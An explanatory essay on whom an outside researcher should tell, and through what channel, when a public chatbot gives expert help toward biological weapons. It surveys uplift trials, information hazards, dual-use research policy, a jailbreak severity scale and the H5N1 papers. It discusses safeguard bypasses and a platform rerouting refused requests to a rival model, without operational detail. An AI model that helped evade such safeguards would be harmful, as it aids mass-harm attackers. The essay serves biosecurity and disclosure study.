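# Who should receive dangerous capability findings about a deployed AI model, and through what channel

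## What a dangerous capability finding is, and what it gives away

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an AI model already in public use can give serious help towards mass harm, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers, the companies and groups that train these models, test for such capabilities, but outsiders come across them too. Suppose a virologist asks a public chatbot why an experiment failed and gets an answer as good as she would expect from a senior colleague. Surprised, she asks about methods that very few laboratories have a legitimate reason to use, and the answers are just as good. She has no connection with the developer, and she has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to tell each of them.

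The scene is invented, but it closely resembles a reported case. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, was so shocked by what a chatbot proposed to him that he had to go out for fresh air, according to *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen* (2026) in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung.

The virologist is a finder, meaning a person or group outside the developer who makes a finding. A result can be a finding regardless of what the developer's safeguards were meant to block. Discovering that a model helps with a weapon is a finding whether the model helps because nobody thought to block the question or only after a clever trick.

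### What does not count as a finding

A dangerous capability finding is different from a report that somebody is misusing a model, though people often confuse the two. The clearest public examples of misuse reports in biology are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of scientists using the company's Claude models for work that could support biological weapons.

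In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers, automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs, blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to host the project, which would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. A reseller's customer used the far stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. In the remaining two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the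 work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The New York Times attributed this partly to the company's uncertainty about their intentions (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

All of this evidence came from accounts and traffic that outsiders cannot see, and Anthropic's main remedy was to ban the accounts. The virologist has no such logs, and her finding applies to the model no matter who uses it, so banning one account would not address it. The categories can still overlap, because a model that drafts a competent poxvirus application in an hour has shown a capability regardless of what one thinks of the customer.

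An incident is an event that has already caused harm. A dangerous capability finding usually comes before any known harm, so the finder, unlike an incident investigator, has a chance that nobody has yet exploited the problem. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor logged the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 exam on which chatbots outscored specialists, and the entry (OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025)) noted no direct harm.

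Dangerous capability findings can be hard to handle the way security researchers usually handle software flaws, which is to tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed date. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, asked how well this practice would suit a problem similar to the virologist's, a hole in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The US cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor, patched or not. Millett doubts that this kind of deadline suits biology, since the hole may have no patch and the resulting threat may have no countermeasure. The practice is even harder to apply to a model that has learned a lot of virology, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

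### Capability and safeguard bypass

Most widely used chatbots have safeguards, including training to refuse certain requests and classifiers that block them. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get answers that the safeguards should block. It is evidence about the safeguards, not about the quality of the answers, since a bypass of a weak model may produce only confident nonsense. A strong model may not need a bypass to give dangerous answers, as in Anthropic's venom and toxin cases.

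The distinction determines how fast anyone can act. A developer that hosts the model, so that every request passes through servers it controls, can often block a known bypass within days if a suitable filter already exists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, published an estimate that the recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Blocking a bypass also leaves the capability in the model's parameters, where anyone who finds another bypass can use it. The blocked user may also turn to another model. In Anthropic's grant-application case, the platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator was back on Claude within days of the ban.

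Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall or patch the copies, and a user with modest skill can train the refusals away. Such models can also do reasonably well on the relevant tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, reports that every model in its comparison scored above the human average of 40% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model that did no better than other open models scored roughly level with human experts on similar material. If the virologist's chatbot runs on open weights, telling the developer first helps her much less, because the developer can fix only the next version.

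### Uplift, and why it is hard to show

"Serious help" has to mean uplift, the usual term for how much more someone can do with the model than with the other tools already available to them. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. Two measurements of uplift, both of models from 2025 or earlier, gave very different results.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical problems, such as working out what went wrong with an experiment, often with a photograph. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit that helped to build the test, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Reviewers removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities.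 OpenAI's o3, the leading model of April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the matched questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median expert. Justen found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025.

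These numbers are startling, but they do not measure uplift. SecureBio itself points out that the test does not measure hazard, since it covers standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes. More importantly, the test compares a model with an expert, and no novice tries to act on the model's advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no bench experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks from late June 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered that summer, with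 the safety classifiers turned off. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without.

The data also do not show that the models made no difference. At growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of conventional statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling. They had planned the trial around much higher completion rates (roughly 19% and 40%). Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

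Results differ for computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the laboratory result with a trial on eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Many of the other trials are too small to be conclusive. One laboratory study listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight participants. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection had 20 people plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus to test whether its own model helped more than a rival's. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but a trial of 20 people is too small to establish that.

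Null results also go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts from the Hong trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, whereas models from 2026 advise more accurately. If bad advice held the novices back more than clumsiness did, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Both pieces come wholly or partly from SecureBio, which has warned about this risk for years, but the transcripts are new evidence. Nobody has yet repeated the Hong trial at that scale with current models.

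The virologist can't run such a trial herself. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. She will almost always have only exam-style evidence, which shows that the model gives expert answers but not whether those answers would enable a beginner to succeed. She therefore has to decide whom to tell before anyone can measure the uplift.

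### The four layers

How much a finding gives away depends on which of its four layers someone passes on. A harmless invented example shows these layers better than a real case could. In this example, a chatbot turns out to be superb at helping people win toys from arcade claw machines.

| Layer | What the finder would be sharing | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | "This chatbot can teach anyone to beat claw machines." | That it can be done, and which chatbot to ask |
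| Evidence | Twenty players with the chatbot won 140 toys in an afternoon; twenty with a search engine won 15. Nearly all the gain came on one manufacturer's machines. | How big the effect is, and where to aim |
| Method | The order of questions that worked, and the photograph of the control panel that went with them | How to get the same answers, until the developer blocks the route |
| Output | The chatbot's instructions | Everything a player needs, with no chatbot involved |

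People underestimate how much the evidence gives away because it looks like bookkeeping. An arcade cheat could use the breakdown by manufacturer to choose a machine, and an attacker could use a biological finding's score for each step of a procedure in the same way. The output is the worst layer to disclose because it no longer depends on the model. If someone copies the instructions on Monday and the developer blocks the method on Tuesday, the copy still works. An exception to this ranking is a method that unlocks every subject, which may be worth more to an attacker than any single answer.

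### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed specifications, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are the obvious kind, and the output layer belongs with them. But a bare idea can be enough for a person with the right training. Bostrom also describes a subtler kind, the attention hazard, in which pointing to a potent possibility raises the risk even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has an enormous number of methods to consider, and a loud warning about one of them shortens the search. So even the headline claim, the least dangerous layer to share, carries some risk.

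*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites accounts that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme, and that the Geneva protocol's renunciation of germ weapons persuaded Japan that Western powers thought them useful. These two episodes show that a warning can backfire, but not how often. Anthropic took a small version of the same risk when it published its account of its five cases. It withheld the specific agents and techniques but named the viruses or virus families in three of the cases.

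Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a disclosure by what it adds to widely available knowledge and by who is likely to misuse it. A harmful project usually needs several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to disclose. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they will probably find an easy fact themselves, so sharing it adds little risk. If they are many and unsophisticated, as they are among the users of a public chatbot, publicising even an easy fact can be risky, because plenty of them would never have found it alone.

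Withholding a finding also carries risks. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Few other groups could then work on a treatment. The secrecy also delayed the discovery of a mistake. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the alarming claims, including the claim about antitoxins. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices them will infer that the idea is valuable.

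### Possible recipients

The layers let the virologist tell each possible recipient a different amount. Her own institution can check her reasoning before she sends the finding anywhere else. The developer needs the method so that it can change the safeguards. Other developers may be selling the same capability without knowing it. Governments can investigate threats and draw on classified knowledge that she lacks. A coordinator receives findings, checks them and passes them to everyone who needs to act, so it could contact some of these recipients for her. People who can build defences, such as vaccine researchers and companies that screen DNA orders, need to know what to prepare for but have little use for the prompts. The public has an interest in knowing what the products it uses can do, but may need only the headline. Millett's warning applies throughout: one person acting alone can publish,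 and so force on everyone else an outcome that the rest of the field would have rejected.

The makers of the Virology Capabilities Test had to choose from much the same options. They left out a small portion of virology that they judged too hazardous, and they sent their results to the major AI companies months before publishing, as Chow reported in the Time article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. In response, xAI published a risk framework that mentioned possible virology safeguards for future versions of its model. OpenAI told Time that it had added new protections to its newly released models. Anthropic published the scores in its model documentation but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

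## How serious the finding is, and who should check it first

Arithmetic shows why Millett worries about one person acting alone. Suppose ten people independently notice that the same chatbot gives expert help with a dangerous virus. Publishing the details would do more harm than good, but each person has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one person publishes, and one publication is enough to do the harm. With twenty people, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 64%.

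Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people can each act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or vain. The person who publishes is the one who most overestimated the benefits, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

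One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept the secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

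The 40% figure holds only if the ten people's errors are independent, everyone wants to do good, and the harm is the same whoever publishes. If they all rely on the same mistaken textbook, they will tend to go wrong together, and if their errors coincide completely, the chance drops back to 5%. A finder who wants attention, or wants to embarrass a company, adds a risk that isn't in the formula. The virologist also has to guess N, which is difficult because the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and she can't tell whether nobody else has noticed or hundreds of others have.

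The argument applies most strongly to publication, because nobody can take it back. If she reports to the developer in confidence and is wrong, she has wasted a few hours of an engineer's time.

### What a second opinion is worth

A finder who knows about the curse can allow for it on her own by requiring a larger apparent benefit before she publishes. In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, each person's estimate of the benefit equals the true value plus a random error. If publishing would do net harm equal to one typical error, a single person wrongly judges it beneficial about 16% of the time, and a group of four contains at least one such person about half the time. With two people, the best policy is for each to publish only if the benefit looks larger than about 0.54 typical errors. With four, the threshold rises to one typical error. Few real finders could do this calculation, as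 Bostrom and colleagues admit.

Asking other people is easier. If the virologist consults two colleagues, and each of the three has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will wrongly favour publication about 0.7% of the time. If all ten finders did this, the chance that somebody publishes would fall from 40% to about 7%. These figures overstate the benefit, because the people a finder knows and trusts tend to share her blind spots. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes an example from research that made flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. A good reviewer for the virologist therefore knows the subject but works outside her group.

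Every person a researcher consults about whether to share a dangerous finding is one more person who knows about it. She can limit what they learn by showing them the headline claim and the evidence first. They need the method only if they have to check that the result is real, and they rarely need the whole output.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers can veto a warning that the public needs, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the warning will be blocked about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. It is a good reason to let reviewers decide by majority instead of giving each a veto.

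A majority can also be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most people with clearance to read them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might properly include outsiders, and that people may remember the lone acts that went well better than the ones that went badly. They also concede that the curse may have done good on balance in times when people were too deferential.

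*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes further. It argues that dissenters already face plenty of pressure, from lost funding to prison, and that anyone who wants them to stay silent should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. It also argues that the curse is less of a concern for weapons technology, because people widely understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals play little part. That reasoning is hard to accept for chatbots, because most people who stumble on a dangerous capability will be well-meaning, and many will never have heard of an information hazard. Armstrong's view fits chatbots better. He argues that the curse matters most where society has no protective measures, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three.

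Much of this disagreement goes away once the headline claim of a finding is separated from its method and output. Ellsberg's defenders want a person to be able to warn the public that something is wrong, and the headline claim is often enough for that. The case for deferring to others is strongest for the method and the output. So a reviewer's objection should count heavily against publishing the prompts, but it should never stop the virologist from telling somebody who can fix the problem.

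### The life sciences' answer

Biologists have tried several ways to avoid leaving such decisions to one person. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. That worked for a small field facing one new technique, but it left universities without a procedure for handling the next worrying experiment.

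In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a more permanent arrangement. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
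- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The report also led to the NSABB, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research of this kind.

Officials call such work dual-use research of concern, or DURC. The United States Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) adapted its definition from the NSABB's. The definition covers life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that could be "directly misapplied to pose ..." to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, national security, or materiel (food, water, equipment and supplies).

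The word "directly" excludes a lot, since almost any biology could eventually help an attacker. The policy narrowed the scope further by covering only work that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven effects. Those effects resembled the Fink list, but they had no separate entry for weapons and included two additions: making a population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. Federal agencies had to search the projects they funded for work that met these criteria. If ordinary precautions could not reduce the risk enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work or stop funding it.

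Agencies see research mostly through proposals and progress reports, while universities and other institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories. The United States Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014), which took effect a year later, therefore made these institutions responsible for the first review. It kept the same 15 agents and seven effects.

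The United States Government's *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced the two policies, covering far more pathogens and listing nine effects. Its definition changed "directly misapplied" to misuse "with no, or only minor, modification", and no longer required the consequences to be "broad". It also explained that an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts should expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which is well short of being confident. A second, stricter category covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the funder's parent department also had to review those projects. The policy was due to start in May 2025, but a presidential order overtook it that month.

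### A review, step by step

For example, a lead researcher studying a dangerous strain of bird flu at a federally funded university laboratory might have realised that one experiment could produce a virus that resists a standard drug. The 2014 policy would have required her to tell her institution's review committee, officially called the institutional review entity, as soon as she saw this, and to include her own view of which effects on the list might apply.

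The committee needed at least five members, with enough scientific range to judge the work and some knowledge of biosafety and biosecurity. Anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest had to step aside. Members first checked that the virus was on the list. They then decided whether the experiment might really produce one of the seven effects. If it could not, the review ended. If it could, they assessed the risks and decided whether the work met the definition of DURC. Either way, the institution had 30 days after the review to notify the funder. If the government had not funded the work, the institution notified the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which passed the notice to a suitable agency.

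Research labeled DURC could still go ahead. The committee weighed the likely benefits, such as better drugs or earlier warning of resistant strains, against the risks. It then worked with the researcher and the funder to draft a plan for reducing the risks. The plan could change the experiment's design, add physical security, or require tests of whether existing treatments still worked. It could also settle what the researcher would publish, when, and to whom. The draft had to reach the funder within 90 days of the DURC decision. The funder had to reply within 30 days and finalize the plan within 60, and the committee then had to review it at least once a year. A researcher who disagreed with the label could appeal.

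It could thus take 150 days to get from the committee's decision to an approved plan. Under the 2024 policy, which allowed the funder 90 days where practicable, it could take 180. Biologists could tolerate such delays because research labelled DURC was not supposed to go ahead until the plan was in place. A public chatbot keeps answering questions while a committee deliberates, so a review of the virologist's finding has to be finished within days.

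The order of the steps is more useful to her than the timetable. The person closest to the work raises the concern and gives an opinion, then people without a stake in the result check that opinion and write down the benefits as well as the dangers. The plan also covers communication from the beginning, rather than leaving it until just before publication.

### What the committees missed

The virologist's finding would never have entered this process, because the virologist typed questions about a virus and did not handle one. When officials drafted the 2014 rules, they asked the public whether to include experiments done entirely on computers, such as modelling. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), two comments favoured the idea and two more asked for guidance on how such reviews would work. The final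 policy covered only research that directly involved unweakened forms of the listed agents.

The United States Government's 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computational work that might produce models able to design a pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. This guidance was voluntary and concerned building models, so it has no instructions for a scientist who tests a chatbot that a company has already released. Her result might well fit the definition of DURC, since she has shown that a model provides knowledge open to misuse, but it falls outside the scope of the rules.

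Review also failed on work that was plainly biological. By 2011, laboratories in the United States and the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird-flu viruses so that they could spread between mammals. The US government helped fund the research, but neither the funders nor the reviewers recognised the dual-use concern before the scientists did the experiments. The concern emerged when the papers were ready for publication, so the NSABB had to decide what to recommend about finished work. The 2012 policy followed within months, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the later rules on enhanced pathogens to the same episode.

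The new rules did not catch much either. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NSABB acknowledged that the earlier policies had captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. One likely reason is that committees relied on researchers to flag experiments, and a researcher excited about a result is badly placed to see it as a threat. Lists of microbes also miss experiments with unlisted microbes, which can be just as worrying.

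Many people were outside the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some of the US rules apply only to certain agents and others only to federally funded research. A university that took federal money for life-science research also had to review its privately funded work with the 15 agents. Companies and private foundations' laboratories without such funding did not have to review theirs, though the government strongly encouraged them to. A person working alone had no committee to go to. Many of those who test chatbots for dangerous capabilities belong to these groups.

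### Grading how serious a bypass is

A committee gives a yes or no answer on DURC, but a finder also needs to know how urgently to act and how many people to tell. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for this purpose for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with a scale that Anthropic first proposed on 30 June 2026. A reported bypass had led to government restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company proposed the scale as it returned the model to service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on the scale, according to Quartz (2026).

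A fuller draft from Anthropic followed, under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from four scores added together:

- **Capability gain** is another name for uplift. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or for a large speed-up of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. A bypass whose output needs an expert to pick out the few good answers scores lower.
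- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. One that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** concerns the effort and skill needed to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

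If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level. Assessors can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the model would have helped attackers a great deal. The same behaviour today gives them nothing, because every scanner also finds the flaw.

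That comparison with other tools is the main thing the DURC criteria lack. A committee applying the DURC definition asks how much harm the knowledge could do, and it may reach the same answer even if the knowledge is in every library. The severity scale has the opposite weakness, because its four scores barely reflect the size of the worst outcome, which appears only in the wording of the top score for capability gain. The scores also do not cover benefits.

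Two hypothetical findings show how the scale works. In the first, a student discovers that one odd phrase makes a chatbot write attack code for hundreds of old software flaws, and posts the phrase on a forum. Free tools already exploit all of these flaws. The second is the virologist's finding. Applying the scale to it is experimental, because Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks.

| | The student's phrase | The virologist's finding |
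|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free tools do the same | High, if the answers are as good as they look |
| Breadth | Wide, but scoring has stopped | Wide, since the answers cover many methods |
| Ease of weaponization | Easy, but scoring has stopped | Very easy to get the answers, slow and difficult to use them |
| Discoverability | Public, but scoring has stopped | Full, because she used no trick |
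| Result | CJS-0 | Near the top or well below it, depending on the third row |

The scale gives a sensible result for the student. His post might attract headlines, but it gives attackers nothing new, and a developer that dropped everything to respond would be wasting its effort. The scale works less well for the virologist because she bypassed nothing, so strictly there is no jailbreak to score. The simplest fix is to treat a plain question as a technique that everybody already has, which gives it the full score for discoverability. In cyber cases a finder can often keep that score low by saying nothing, but the virologist can't, because the next curious user may ask the same question.

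### What has to change for biology

Ease of weaponization needs the most work. Anthropic describes it both as the human effort needed to turn a technique into a running attack and as the skill with language models that a user needs. In cybersecurity these usually go together, because a model can write the code and run it. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that in biology, a user who has excellent instructions must still obtain materials, find equipment and do the laboratory work. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear line. A biological version of the scale should therefore score how easy it is to get the answers separately from how easy it is to act on them.

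The capability score would have to give enough weight to how much a model helps novices. Anthropic's rubric gives most weight to output that helps experts, which is reasonable where experts do the worst damage. In biology, Lewis and colleagues worried instead about the large number of people who could never have caused serious harm alone. A model that taught novices what every virologist knows would do little for experts but might still add a great deal of risk. Nobody can measure this quickly, since the Hong trial was long and expensive, so a reviewer should give a range of scores and say what evidence would narrow it.

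Breadth also means something different in biology. A technique that works on one software flaw is usually a small problem, but one pathogen may be enough to cause a large one. An outbreak spreads by itself and a vaccine takes months at best, so a biological scale also needs a score for the severity of the worst plausible outcome. The phrase "broad potential consequences" in the DURC definition is a starting point.

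Atanda and colleagues at the think tank RAND have built a framework that includes this missing piece. They wrote it for their own centre, which studies biological threats, including those that involve AI. They concentrated on information because the centre produces reports and data rather than viruses. Researchers fill in a first form before a project begins. It takes under half an hour, and a project with no hazardous information passes after one question. They fill in a longer form within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever is sooner. This form asks them to rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and the two averages place the project in a five-by-five grid. They complete both forms again at the end of the project, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

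The grid leads to four outcomes:

1. The researchers proceed and publish normally.
2. They proceed, but leave out hazardous parts such as the methods or sensitive data.
3. They proceed and share the results only with people who need them.
4. They do not do the research.

A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls under the second outcome. For a finding about a chatbot, that would mean publishing the headline and carefully chosen evidence while withholding the method and the output. The fourth outcome comes too late for someone who has already made the discovery, although it could still be a reason to stop probing the model for more.

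Atanda and colleagues acknowledge the grid's biggest flaw, which is that its lowest likelihood band can contain both a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, the first carries a hundred times the expected harm. Severe but unlikely events, which include many biological findings, can therefore be rated as intermediate risks, and they advise special care with these. Another weakness is that the centre makes every review decision itself. Its leaders can consult a board with outside experts on hard cases, but the board only advises. That is workable for a research group checking its own reports, but a developer using the same arrangement would be judging its own product.

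Reviewers also need to know which biological knowledge warrants concern, because the model that worries the virologist also helps thousands of students and doctors. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that sorts biological material into three sets: content whose misuse could contribute to a catastrophe, biomedical dual-use research of concern, and related biology that is mostly harmless. The test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, including disguised ones, while answering ordinary ones.

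A reviewer could sort the virologist's examples the same way. If they all belong with related biology, she has probably found only that the model is a good biology tutor. A few in the most dangerous set would justify calling the developer that day. BioTIER scores only refusals, though, so someone still has to judge whether the answers are any good.

### A reviewer for someone with no institution

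If the virologist works at a university, she can take her finding to its biosafety committee or to the person responsible for dual-use research, and ask for an answer within days. The committee may know little about AI, but it can judge the biology. An independent tester or a retired scientist has no obvious person or committee to ask.

The official system nearly offered a solution, because it already let committees review other institutions' work. Under the 2014 policy, an institution could use an outside committee, such as one at a neighbouring university or a commercial review company, and a funding agency could act as the committee for poorer institutions abroad. The 2024 policy kept both options. However, these arrangements were for institutions with federal grants, and no committee had a duty to review a worrying chat log from a stranger.

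The NSABB might have filled the gap. Atanda and colleagues cite Snyder and others, who argue that the government intended the board to give technical help on difficult dual-use cases when needed. Officials rarely consulted it, and it has offered no such help since the H5N1 controversy of 2012. SecureBio has called on the US government to give independent evaluators proper access to advanced models, which would create more people qualified to judge a finding. The proposal covers testing on behalf of developers and government buyers, so it would not by itself give a person who discovers a dangerous capability alone someone to contact.

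For now she has to assemble her own review. Two people are enough if one knows the biology, the other knows how these models behave, and neither is a close collaborator or an employee of the developer. She can ask a nearby university's biosafety officer to suggest someone who knows the biology. Specialist groups such as SecureBio have people with both kinds of knowledge, though she would have to ask whether they will review the finding. In the first message she should send only the main claim and her estimate of its seriousness, without prompts or output. Reviewers who agree to help can tell her whether the model's answers are correct, how much they add to what a search engine provides, and how bad the worst realistic misuse would be.

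If nobody suitable replies within a few days, the finder can use a fallback from Bostrom and colleagues, which is to imagine everyone else who might hold the same finding and publish only if she believes most of them would. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so this is a poor substitute for a second opinion. The fallback applies only to publication, and the lack of a reviewer is no reason to withhold the finding from the people who could act on it.

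## The H5N1 papers and the attempt at redaction

The NSABB's review of two bird-flu papers in 2011 and 2012 is the best-documented case of a government board deciding who may see a dangerous finding. Unlike the virologist, the board had 23 members, security clearances and authors who would answer its questions. One member was David Relman, who was shocked by a chatbot years later. In late 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions and giving the details only to people who needed them. It had abandoned that plan by the end of March 2012, and both papers were later published without the proposed redactions.

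The papers concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. It had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections, though the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases went uncounted. It hardly ever passed from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people.

### Two experiments and a conference talk

Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam investigated that question with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both worked with ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people.

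The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that Kawaoka's group made a hybrid of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic strain. The hybrid spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. It killed none of them, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's group altered bird flu itself and passed it from ferret to ferret until it too spread through the air. The ferrets that caught this virus through the air also survived, but for months few people outside the group knew that.

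Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) reports that it was the talk of the meeting, while Kawaoka's similar work attracted no such attention. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news", and said the virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Newspapers took up the story, and it soon emerged that he had submitted a paper to the journal *Science* and planned to publish the details.

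Before the NSABB saw the paper, Fouchier had released its main claim and a rough outline of the method, so the board could only decide about the rest.

### The first review

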